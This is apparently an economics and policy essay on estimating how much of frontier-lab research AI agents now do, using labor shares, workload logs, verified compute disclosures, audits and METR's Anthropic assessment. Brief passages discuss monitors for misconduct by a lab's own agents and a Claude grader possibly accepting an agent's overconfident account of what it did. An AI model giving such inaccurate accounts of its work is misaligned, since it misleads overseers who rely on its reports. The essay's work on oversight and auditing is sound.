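The factor *x* accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If they can predict the result of a full-size run from one that uses a thousandth of the compute, *x* is 1,000. For a given *x*, the price of an experiment is now proportional to the price of compute multiplied by the size of the frontier model.

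Suppose the price of computing halves over a year while the amount needed to train a frontier model grows 4.5 times. That growth rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier's size then costs 2.25 times as much as before. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is 0.5, which makes them complements, the staff share falls from 30 to 22 percent, even though chips are cheaper and the lab has no agents.

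The best case therefore fails when experiments get more expensive, even if computing gets cheaper. It fails by more when researchers and experiments complement each other more strongly. With an elasticity of zero, the same lab's share would drop to 16 percent. This may well describe the first of the two labs, which spent its extra $1 billion on larger models.

How fast experiments have to grow is uncertain. If researchers get better at learning from small tests, *x* rises and an experiment needs less compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5 times. This suggests that some improvements hardly show up in small tests, so a lab that relied on those tests would miss them. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with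 the size of training runs.

Counting both agents and experiments as compute is also a problem because they may relate to staff differently. Agents can do a programmer's job, so they probably substitute for staff quite easily, while experiments may complement both staff and agents. There is then no single elasticity between staff and compute. Grossman and Oberfield (2022) make the same point about factories in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*. An overall elasticity between labor and capital doesn't help to predict what happens when robots become cheaper relative to buildings.

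Estimates from other models of AI research can mislead for the same reason. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, which measures how readily one research task replaces another, so it isn't evidence that staff and compute are complements. "Compute" in his model means only the inference that runs automated researchers and excludes experiment compute. His estimate therefore can't be used to predict how a lab's staff share responds when experiments become cheaper.

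### Why spending data can't separate the causes

Suppose someone nevertheless accepts the simple model and has perfect figures for pay, compute spending and prices. In the example lab, the staff share fell from 30 to 25 percent while the price of chip time halved relative to that of staff time. The table shows the change in *g*, the task content of labor, that the task equation implies for three elasticities.

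| Elasticity of substitution | Staff share after the price change alone | Task content of labor that explains a share of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 19%, down from 30% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 25%, down from 30% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 40%, up from 30% |

All three rows fit the lab's figures exactly. In the first, the lab has moved more than a third of its staff's task content to compute. In the last, people have taken on a larger part of the research, and cheap chips alone account for the fall in the share. More years of data don't help tell the rows apart, because each year adds one new value of the share and one new unknown value of *g*.

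Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved a general version of this result in 1978. They studied biased technical change, which raises the productivity of one input more than that of another, and automation raises the same difficulty. As Stewart and Li describe the theorem, all observable market data from a single economy are consistent with any elasticity, if the bias can be freely chosen to match. An economist therefore has to assume something about the bias to estimate the elasticity, and vice versa.

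Grossman and Oberfield compare the problem to estimating demand from market prices. If the price of coffee rises by 10 percent and people buy 5 percent less, buyers may not be very sensitive to price, or they may be quite sensitive but a growing taste for coffee kept sales from falling further. To learn how buyers respond to price, an economist needs an event that affects only the supply, such as a frost. For a lab, the equivalent would be a change in the price of chips or staff unrelated to research methods. A new tariff on chips might qualify, but a salary increase that followed the arrival of better agents would not.

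In manufacturing, researchers have found the variation they need by comparing many factories. Grossman and Oberfield describe work by Devesh Raval that used differences in local labor supply, caused partly by how pleasant a place is to live, to see how individual plants responded to wages. He found elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval also compared plants at one point in time, so they didn't have to assume anything about how technology had changed. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they use similar chips and recruit many of the same people, which leaves little independent variation to study.

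A common shortcut is to assume that technology changes along a steady trend and attribute the remaining movement to prices. Grossman and Oberfield argue that this assumes the problem away. The assumption is especially doubtful for labs, where agents went from a minor tool to a large part of daily work within months.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) were more optimistic. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, they used simulated data to show that one can estimate both the elasticity and the bias under certain conditions. Their method fits the production function together with the conditions for choosing inputs. Stewart and Li applied a method of this kind to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, which they considered unusually well suited to it. They found several solutions and couldn't separate the elasticity from the bias with any confidence. Applying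 the method to AI labs would also require a measure of research output, and there is no agreed measure.

Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to chip prices. Their estimate based on research compute was 2.58, which would make staff and compute strong substitutes. When they used near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that staff and compute can't replace each other at all.

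For the example lab, the first estimate implies that halving the price of chip time would lower the staff share from 30 to 13 percent. An elasticity of zero implies that the share would rise to 46 percent, if frontier models stayed the same size. We can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments practically constant, which is a severe weakness in the second estimate. They also had to piece together many of the wages from sources such as job postings.

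Their study does offer some evidence about the share itself. They assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labor before 2025, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Over those years, wages fell as a share of the estimated total. If the estimates are roughly right, the staff share was already falling at these labs before agents could have been responsible.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could find out more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

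The answers would need to be very precise. For a lab that minimizes its costs and has a 30 percent staff share, doubling staff alone would increase research effort by 18 percent if the elasticity were 0.5, 23 percent if it were 1, and 26 percent if it were 2. Few managers could tell these increases apart. If the question were about ten times the staff, the increases would be 37, 100 and 172 percent, which are much easier to tell apart, but managers have no experience of such a change.

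If the two labs with a 15 percent staff share pay the same prices for staff and chips, the task equation gives both the same value of *g*, so knowing the exact elasticity would not distinguish them. The equation counts both the first lab's larger experiments and the second lab's agents as research becoming more dependent on compute. Telling the labs apart requires information about what each used its chips for.

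## How compute records can separate agents from experiments

Both labs spend $300 million on staff and $1.7 billion on research compute, but a reader could tell them apart with a workload log, which records each computing job's purpose, user, model and chip-hours. At the lab that trains larger models, the log would list training runs and tests that people started. The log at the lab that relies on agents would also include $500 million of inference by models that write code and watch runs.

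Labs already hold much of this information because the software that assigns jobs to machines needs a record of who requested chips, how many and for how long. Jobs can run without a stated purpose, so the purpose is usually the hardest field to fill in.

### From a list of jobs to a share

Someone first has to assign each job to a class, such as agent inference, experiment or customer service. The table shows four invented entries from the day an agent repaired a crashed training script.

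| Job | Started by | Chip-hours | H100-hours | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the log and fixes the script | Engineer | 40 on Trainium2 | 26 | Agent inference |
| Test run that repeats the crash | Agent | 16 on H100 | 16 | Experiment |
| Training run restarts | Engineer | 20,000 on GB200 | 50,600 | Experiment |
| Chat requests | Customers | 500 on Trainium2 | 328 | Left out |

The H100-hours column gives time on different chips in a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, with Nvidia's H100 as the standard. By its figures, an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66 H100-hours and an hour on Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53.

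The choice of unit can substantially change agents' measured share of compute. If agents use 100,000 hours on Trainium2 and experiments use 100,000 hours on GB200s, agents account for half of the raw chip-hours but only 21 percent of the H100-hours. Converting to H100-hours may also understate what some chips contribute to agents' work, because memory speed often limits how fast a model generates text.

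To get agents' share of spending, which neither figure measures, the lab has to multiply each job's chip-hours by that chip's hourly cost. If an hour costs $1.50 on Trainium2 and $4 on a GB200, agents account for 27 percent of the bill. The lab also has to decide how to assign the cost of idle chips, then total the costs for each class of job and have an outside auditor check the result.

A lab could publish the outcome without revealing any dollar amounts. Write *s* for the staff share and *a* for the fraction of research compute spending that goes to agent inference. Then

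agent-inclusive labor share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*.

Both labs have an *s* of 15 percent. At the lab that relies on agents, *a* is 500 / 1,700, or 29 percent, so its agent-inclusive share is 40 percent. At the other lab, *a* is zero.

### Metric 12 and Anthropic's July figures

Metric 12 in the list by Chan and colleagues is the distribution of compute usage. They cite You (2025) as an example of an estimate from public sources.

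The capital share is roughly 1 − *s*, and a detailed enough version of Metric 12 would supply *a*, so the two would complement each other well. But a reader can find *a* only if the lab reports agent inference as a separate use. If a lab reported a distribution across only training, other research and customers, its agents' compute would be included in "other research".

Chan and colleagues also point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and other intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. An agent's transcript usually contains the instruction it received, so a lab could use transcripts to fill in the purpose of many jobs.

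Anthropic has published figures. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for the whole industry: how a company allocates its compute, how agents are overseen, and how much AI research is done by AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

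According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, and "AI-driven research and development" used about 12 percent. Compute used by an agent doing safety research could count toward both, so the two percentages shouldn't be added.

The 12 percent figure is the closest any frontier lab has come to disclosing *a*. EconoTimes doesn't explain whether the figure covers only the inference that runs the agents or also the experiments they launch. If it includes experiments, *a* could be much smaller. But "AI-driven" may exclude agents that work under a researcher's close direction, in which case *a* could be larger.

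What the figure could imply depends on Anthropic's staff share. The company's accounts combine compute for research and for serving customers in one line, but Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing gives a rough split. Most of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If research also took two thirds of compute in the third quarter, and research staff earned between half and three quarters of all pay, the staff share was between 12 and 16 percent.

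The table applies the formula to that range, assuming that the week in July was typical of the quarter and that Anthropic's percentages of compute match its percentages of spending.

| What the 12 percent covers | *a* | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents' own inference | 12% | 22% to 26% |
| One quarter inference, three quarters experiments that agents launch | 3% | 14% to 19% |

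Agents would account for between 38 and 48 percent of Anthropic's spending on research labor if *a* is 12 percent, and between 13 and 19 percent if *a* is 3 percent. A clearer definition from the company would narrow this uncertainty more than a more precise estimate would.

A figure from a single week can also mislead. Suppose agents use 12 of a lab's 100 units of research compute one week, and the next week a large training run raises all other use from 88 units to 132. The agents' share falls from 12 percent to about 8 percent, although they do as much work as before. A quarterly average would be more informative, especially if the lab also published the weekly highs and lows.

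### Verified disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) contains the most detailed design. It proposes that AI companies slow the development of more capable models by moving compute to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. So that others could trust a promise to do this, companies would publish Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, in which an independent auditor confirms how they used their chips.

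Each company would keep a database that accounts for all its compute. Every entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields would depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | User field | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents that it started, and the agent that started it |
| Customer inference | API key or login | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
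| Internal inference | API key | Model, tokens and transcript | Whether the output feeds into training, and research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and transcript | Jobs that it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind a request. The log would omit transcripts that the company has agreed not to keep.

The company would then convert its chip-hours to a common unit, use both AI and people to classify the jobs, and estimate how much compute went unused. Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would include the conversion ratios, the estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't advance capabilities.

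In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, capabilities research accounts for 64 percent of compute, serving customers 19 percent, misuse monitoring 4 percent, other research 4 percent, and idle chips 7 percent. The remaining 2 percent serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on, so they add it to capabilities research, for a total of 66 percent.

Agent inference has no separate entry in this example. Dean and Larsen define internal inference to include the company's coding agents, its evaluations of models, and model output during reinforcement learning. They divide it only by whether it advances capabilities. The 64 percent therefore includes both the training run for the next model and the inference of an agent that writes code for it. A reader who saw this disclosure and knew that the lab's staff share was 15 percent could conclude only that the agent-inclusive share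 was between 15 and 100 percent.

The database would be far more useful than the disclosure, because an analyst could get a reasonable estimate of *A* by selecting the internal inference that didn't feed into training and removing the evaluations. A lab that had built the database could add the estimate to its report as one more line with little extra work.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. Suppose this means 6 percent of all compute. That error is small for a class that uses 64 percent of compute, but it matters more for agents, which may use much less. If the $1.7 billion of research compute at the lab that relies on agents is 68 percent of its total, as in the example disclosure, 6 percent of the total is $150 million. If the whole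 error fell between agents and experiments, the true cost of agents could be between $350 million and $650 million, and the agent-inclusive share between 32.5 and 47.5 percent. The other lab's share of 15 percent is still outside this range, so even a log with this much error would be enough to tell the two labs apart.

### Jobs that are hard to classify

Some inference inside a lab does the work of a researcher, and some is part of an experiment. A sensible test is whether someone on the research staff would otherwise have had to do the task. An auditor can't observe that directly, but can usually see where a job's output went. The job was probably agent inference if its output went into the lab's code or to someone on the staff who had asked for it, and probably part of an experiment if the output went into a training run or a table of test scores.

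Reinforcement learning is the most expensive of the difficult cases. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes successful behavior more likely. Each attempt is inference, and it can look just like an agent's work. The model might read an error message, edit a file and run the code again. But the attempts belong with experiments, because the bug is an exercise and nobody at the lab needed it fixed.

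Mistaking other inference for agent work can make the two labs look identical. Suppose the lab without agents spends $500 million of its $1.7 billion on these attempts, on synthetic data and on models that grade answers. If all of this is listed in its log as "internal inference" and a reader counts it as spending on agents, the lab's agent-inclusive share comes to 40 percent, the same as at the lab where agents do much of the research.

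The log field that shows whether output feeds into training would catch most such cases, but labs can also train on real work. An engineer's agent might repair a script, and a month later the lab might add the transcript to its training data. The repair should still count as agent inference, because the lab needed it whether or not the transcript was used for training. The log should therefore classify a job by the first use of its output.

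Synthetic data belongs with experiments for the same reason the attempts do. Labs have also paid people to write training examples, so a model that writes them may replace human labor. But these writers are mostly contractors, whose fees count as data costs and were never part of the staff share. If the model's cost counted as labor, the agent-inclusive share would rise even though no work had moved from the research staff. But an agent that decides what data to produce and writes the program to produce it is doing a researcher's job, so its inference counts as labor.

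Models that check other models do several kinds of work. A grader that scores answers during training is part of the experiment. A model that reviews code before a colleague merges it, or watches a training run for crashes, does work an engineer used to do, so its compute counts as agent inference. A monitor that looks for misconduct by the lab's own agents is part of the cost of using them, like a supervisor's pay. A monitor that looks for misuse by customers is part of the cost of serving them, and the staff share excludes it. Dean and Larsen's log would make it possible to separate these uses by linking each monitor to the jobs it watches.

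When an agent launches an experiment, the lab should record the agent's inference separately from the experiment's compute. Suppose an agent uses $2,000 of inference to plan a test and write the code, then starts training runs that cost $40,000. The $2,000 is agent inference, which counts as labor, and the $40,000 is experiment compute. A researcher's salary likewise doesn't include the cost of the chips she uses. If the agent starts other agents to help with the code, their inference is labor too. But if it starts them to measure how well a new model performs as an agent, their inference is experiment compute, because they are the subject of the experiment.

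| Job | Class | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | Experiment | Output goes to a training run |
| Synthetic training data | Experiment | Output goes to a dataset |
| Grader for training or tests | Experiment | Scores go to a training run or test results |
| Code review, or a watch for crashes | Agent inference | Comments go to staff or other agents |
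| Monitor of the lab's own agents | Agent inference, on a separate line | Link to the agents it monitors |
| Monitor of customers' use | Left out | Link to customers' requests |
| Agent that plans and launches a test | Agent inference | Link to the jobs it launched |
| The test that the agent launches | Experiment | The agent appears as the job's starter |

To see how much depends on these rules, suppose the lab that relies on agents spends $440 million of its $500 million of agent inference on coding and research, and $60 million on code review and monitoring. Its $1.2 billion of experiment compute consists of $300 million for attempts during reinforcement learning, $100 million for synthetic data, $50 million for graders and $750 million for training runs. Agents launched $400 million of the training runs. Each row after the first in the next table makes one change to the rules.

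| Change to the rules | Counted as agents | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 40% |
| Count code review and monitoring as experiments | $440 million | 37% |
| Count synthetic data as agents | $600 million | 45% |
| Count reinforcement learning attempts as agents | $800 million | 55% |
| Count training runs that agents launched as agents | $900 million | 60% |
| Count all inference as agents | $950 million | 62.5% |

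The staff share is 15 percent in every row. If the lab reclassified its reinforcement learning attempts from one year to the next, its agent-inclusive share could rise by 15 percentage points even if the staff and agents did the same work. The lab should therefore publish its classification rules with the figure and recalculate the earlier year's figure when the rules change.

### Classifying jobs by their effect on capabilities

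Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a different way to classify activities. They want a definition that a law or voluntary agreement could use to restrict compute used to make AI more capable. Restricting the activities it covers should slow progress substantially, even if companies rename their projects to avoid the restriction. Experts should also mostly agree on which activities count.

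They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Theirs leaves out some uses, such as narrow safety work and narrow product development, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They suggest dropping some of these exceptions if the definition proves hard to apply.

This definition classifies jobs by what they achieve, but calculating the agent-inclusive share requires classifying them by who or what does the work. A lab could therefore apply the definition perfectly and still have no estimate of *A*. An agent that improves a training method and an experiment that tests the method both advance capabilities, so they fall into the same class. An agent that works on a narrow safety project falls outside that class, even though it is also doing research labor.

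Westover and Sheffield would also rather overcount capabilities work than undercount it. That makes sense for a limit on compute, where the main danger is that companies will get around it. It doesn't suit a measurement of labor, because counting experiments as agents exaggerates automation, while the reverse error hides it.

Another of their principles is that activities that use little compute hardly matter. For the agent-inclusive share, this holds for whole activities but not for individual jobs. One coding task may cost only a few dollars, so a log that dropped every job under $1,000 could omit nearly all the agents' work while keeping the training runs. The lab should add up the jobs in each class before deciding whether that class is negligible.

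### Relabeling and audits

Once anything depends on the figures, a lab has a reason to label its compute use in its own favor. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute. A lab that used 64 percent for such research would have to move about three quarters of that compute to other work, or relabel it. The two attacks that most worry Larsen and Dean are misclassifying research and using compute outside the company.

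EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents. If a rule held agents to 20 percent of research compute, the lab that relies on them could spend $340 million on agents instead of $500 million. If it kept spending $500 million but labeled $160 million of that as evaluations, its reported agent-inclusive share would fall from 40 to 32 percent with no change in the research. A lab that wanted to impress investors with its automation might instead count reinforcement learning as agents' work.

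Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes. They want standards that are harder to game but don't discourage companies from reducing risks. For example, if monitoring counted toward a limit on agents, a lab could make room for more agents by monitoring them less, so these monitors get a separate line.

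In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors have to establish both that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. They can start by checking whether the chip-hours add up. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 3.36 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 3 million and the lab reports that 7 percent stood idle, about 125,000 chip-hours are missing, or nearly 4 percent of the total. The logging software could be at fault, but if agents are supposed to use 5 percent of the cluster, the lab could also have used the missing hours to run almost as much agent work again.

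To check the labels, auditors can take a random sample and read the code or the transcripts. If a fraction *f* of the compute in a class has the wrong label, and they draw 30 projects in proportion to compute, then

probability of drawing at least one mislabeled project = 1 − (1 − *f*)^30.

Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects has a 96 percent chance of including a mislabeled one if a tenth of the compute has the wrong label, but only a 45 percent chance if a fiftieth does. The auditors also have to recognize the mislabeled project when they see it. The sample covers only projects that the company places outside capabilities research. It would therefore miss coding agents that a lab presented as experiments, since both count as capabilities research. Auditors who want to check *A* need a separate sample of internal inference and experiments.

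Links between jobs would help separate agents from experiments. If a series of jobs labeled "evaluations" launched training runs and changed files in the lab's main code, they were probably agents at work. Hardware measurements are less useful. They might distinguish a large training run from inference, but an agent repairing real code and a model practicing on invented bugs can put much the same load on the chips.

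A lab's own log also omits agents that run elsewhere. Lifland mentions that a company could use another company's model for its research. The agents would then run on chips the auditor doesn't supervise, and the evidence of their work would be an invoice. The auditor has to add such bills to *A* and should compare the log with the lab's payments to other AI companies.

Dean and Larsen accept that an audit could still miss deception by executives or a conspiracy that the leadership doesn't know about. They recommend that companies make the disclosures through a channel that punishes false reports. A chief executive who is liable for the numbers has a good reason to check them before reporting them. Dean and Larsen would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

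### Confidentiality

A complete workload log lists each project's datasets, code, owner and compute, so a competitor could use it to learn which ideas had received a hundred times more chips since the spring. No lab will publish such a log, so the case for using one depends on whether a lab can publish a few totals and show the entries only to auditors.

Anthropic has taken some steps toward this. It plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, who will have similar access to its internal risk assessment teams and will monitor measurements such as its compute allocation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published one of the first results of high-level access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had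 found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't check it. They couldn't check the agent-inclusive share either if the auditor certified a number without publishing the rules for reinforcement learning, monitors and the other difficult jobs. Those rules reveal little about a lab's techniques, and they affect the result more than most individual entries do.

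Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less important than verification. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports with industry-wide totals, which would protect the labs even better. But with so few frontier labs, an industry total can hide large differences between them. If agents used 30 percent of research compute at one lab and 5 percent at three others of the same size, the average would be about 11 percent.

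The objection is weakest for *a*. Anthropic has already published a figure that is at least similar, its 12 percent, and competitors can't learn the size of a lab's research budget or what the lab is working on from a single percentage. They can learn how far the lab has gone in using agents, which some labs may consider sensitive.

### What outsiders can estimate without a log

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on how outsiders could check claims about AI development, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that may be verifiable now or in the near future. Outsiders can estimate the amount much more easily than the allocation.

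Epoch AI estimates that the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It based this on OpenAI's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the time, the power needs of different Nvidia chips, and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The close agreement is encouraging, although for the end of 2024 the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

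Estimates for Anthropic are less certain. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but according to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic's data center capacity at the end of that year was roughly three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or that the two figures may measure different things. It is also unclear how to treat Amazon, Google and Microsoft when they run a lab's models for their own customers, a choice that Epoch AI thinks could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

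Such totals can expose a very large omission from a lab's log but are too imprecise to reveal a smaller one. If OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents and reported 1.4 million, it would have left out a fifth of its compute, and the reported figure would still fall within Epoch AI's interval. An auditor with access to the company's contracts and power readings could estimate the total much more precisely.

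The totals also don't show how much compute agents use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that the estimates cover research, training and inference together. Financial reports can sometimes separate compute for research from compute for serving customers, as Anthropic's filing roughly does, but they can't separate the compute used by agents from the compute used by experiments.

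## What other evidence can confirm or contradict the shares

A workload log can show that a lab spent $500 million on agents, but not how much research that money produced. An agent that rewrites the same function all night can use more inference than one that finds the bug in ten minutes. Before concluding that agents have taken over research, a reader needs to know how many researchers the lab employs, how they spend their time, which tasks agents complete, and how much progress the lab's experiments produce.

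### Headcount and researchers' time

Headcount shows whether a lab with a larger payroll has hired more researchers or given raises to the ones it had. Metric 11 in the list by Chan and colleagues covers the number and seniority of a company's AI researchers and the distribution of their performance, which the company could estimate from salaries or from the compute each researcher receives. Labs already have these data. Chan and colleagues read a falling headcount as a sign of automation. They also expect useful AI tools to widen the performance gap between researchers, presumably because some people get much more out of agents than others.

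A fall in the number of researchers and more unequal compute budgets are both weak evidence on their own. A lab that runs short of money also loses researchers, and a lab whose agents make each researcher more productive may hire more researchers. Compute budgets also become more unequal when a lab gives most of its new chips to the team behind one very large training run, which is experiment scaling rather than agent labor.

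Metric 8 is more informative. It measures how researchers divide their time, as recorded by automatic time-tracking software. Suppose researchers at the example lab spent half their week writing code last year and spend a fifth of it writing code this year. Then 30 percent of staff time, which costs the lab $90 million a year, has moved to other activities. Experiment scaling alone wouldn't cause such a large change, because the same people would still be writing the tests.

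What researchers now do with the time also matters. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could shift people toward checking that experiments are sound, and the metric would capture time spent on oversight. If researchers now spend the whole 30 percent reviewing agents' code, the lab has gained much less than $90 million of work.

Someone still has to build the software, and employees may object to it. It will also make mistakes, since a researcher looking at a training curve may be planning her next experiment or waiting for an agent to finish. But a fall from half the week to a fifth is large enough to show up in rough data.

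### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

Benchmarks are a poor guide to which tasks agents complete inside a lab. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, AI systems went from about 20 percent to saturation in fifteen months. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from within AI companies.

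Anthropic published evidence of this kind in September 2026, as one of its three proposed measurements. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned each kind a level of automation.

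The levels come from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. This seems to be roughly what Anthropic means by "AI-led". Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent, but none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

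The most obvious weakness is that Claude did the work, investigated it and graded it. A separate copy of the model may make the same mistakes as the first, such as accepting an agent's confident account of what it did. Anthropic could test this by having people grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change. Each task has to cross a threshold to count as AI-led, so a modest improvement in agents can move many tasks across at once, which makes extrapolation risky. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, the tasks humans still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

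The task list is a problem for comparisons over time too. If Anthropic graded February's work using a list drawn up from July's records, the list left out tasks people did in February but had dropped by July. The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Choosing the design of the next model and redrawing a chart might each count as one task, but the first is far more important.

Even if this measure were perfect, we could infer little about spending from it. Suppose agents do 26 percent of the research labor at the example lab, measured by what people would charge for it, and staff do the other 74 percent for $300 million. The agents' work is then worth about $105 million. If the lab also spends $700 million on experiments, the two shares still depend heavily on what the agents cost.

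| Cost of the agents' work | Staff share | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|
| As much as people would charge | 27.1% | 36.7% |
| A tenth as much | 29.7% | 30.7% |

In the second row, agents do a quarter of the work and the staff share has barely moved from 30 percent, so a steady staff share doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26 percent. The company's estimate that AI-driven research used 12 percent of its research compute in July doesn't contradict it either, because the 26 percent is a share of work, not of compute.

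### When agents change the work

A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the fraction of work done by AIs a "relatively useless" measure because having AIs changes what work a company does. A simple numerical example can show the problem.

Suppose a lab's staff complete 1,000 tasks a month. In one scenario, they keep doing all of them, and agents add 500 charts and summaries that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make. In another, agents do 500 of the staff's tasks, and the staff use the freed time for 500 new ones. Agents do a third of the 1,500 tasks in both scenarios, but they have taken over none of the original work in the first and half of it in the second.

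Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a measure that avoids counting tasks. The measure is how much faster employees would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is now. If they would have to work four times as fast, AI provides "4x serial labor acceleration". The post describes a figure that high as very unlikely for Anthropic. The commenter prefers this approach but says it is imperfect. Even very fast people would write less code by hand than people with agents produce, because code would still take them more effort, and they would spend more of their time on other things.

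The bigger difficulty is getting a reliable answer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own experience that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

Experiments can underestimate how much AI speeds up work if participants hold back the tasks on which it helps most. In a study of this kind with software developers, which METR (2026) discussed in February, one participant admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case the study made him do them without AI.

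Giving everyone the same task prevents differences in task choice from affecting the measured speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, and making a script faster is easier to score than most research.

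A lab could apply the same idea to its whole research organization by keeping a list of last year's tasks and testing how many of them agents can complete now. This test would not capture the value of new work that only agents make affordable, but it suits the question behind the staff share, which is whether agents have taken over work that people did or would otherwise have done.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

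Another approach is to measure whether the lab is progressing faster, without looking at individual tasks. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026, with more access than outsiders normally get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

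Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free tokens. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models was still restricted.

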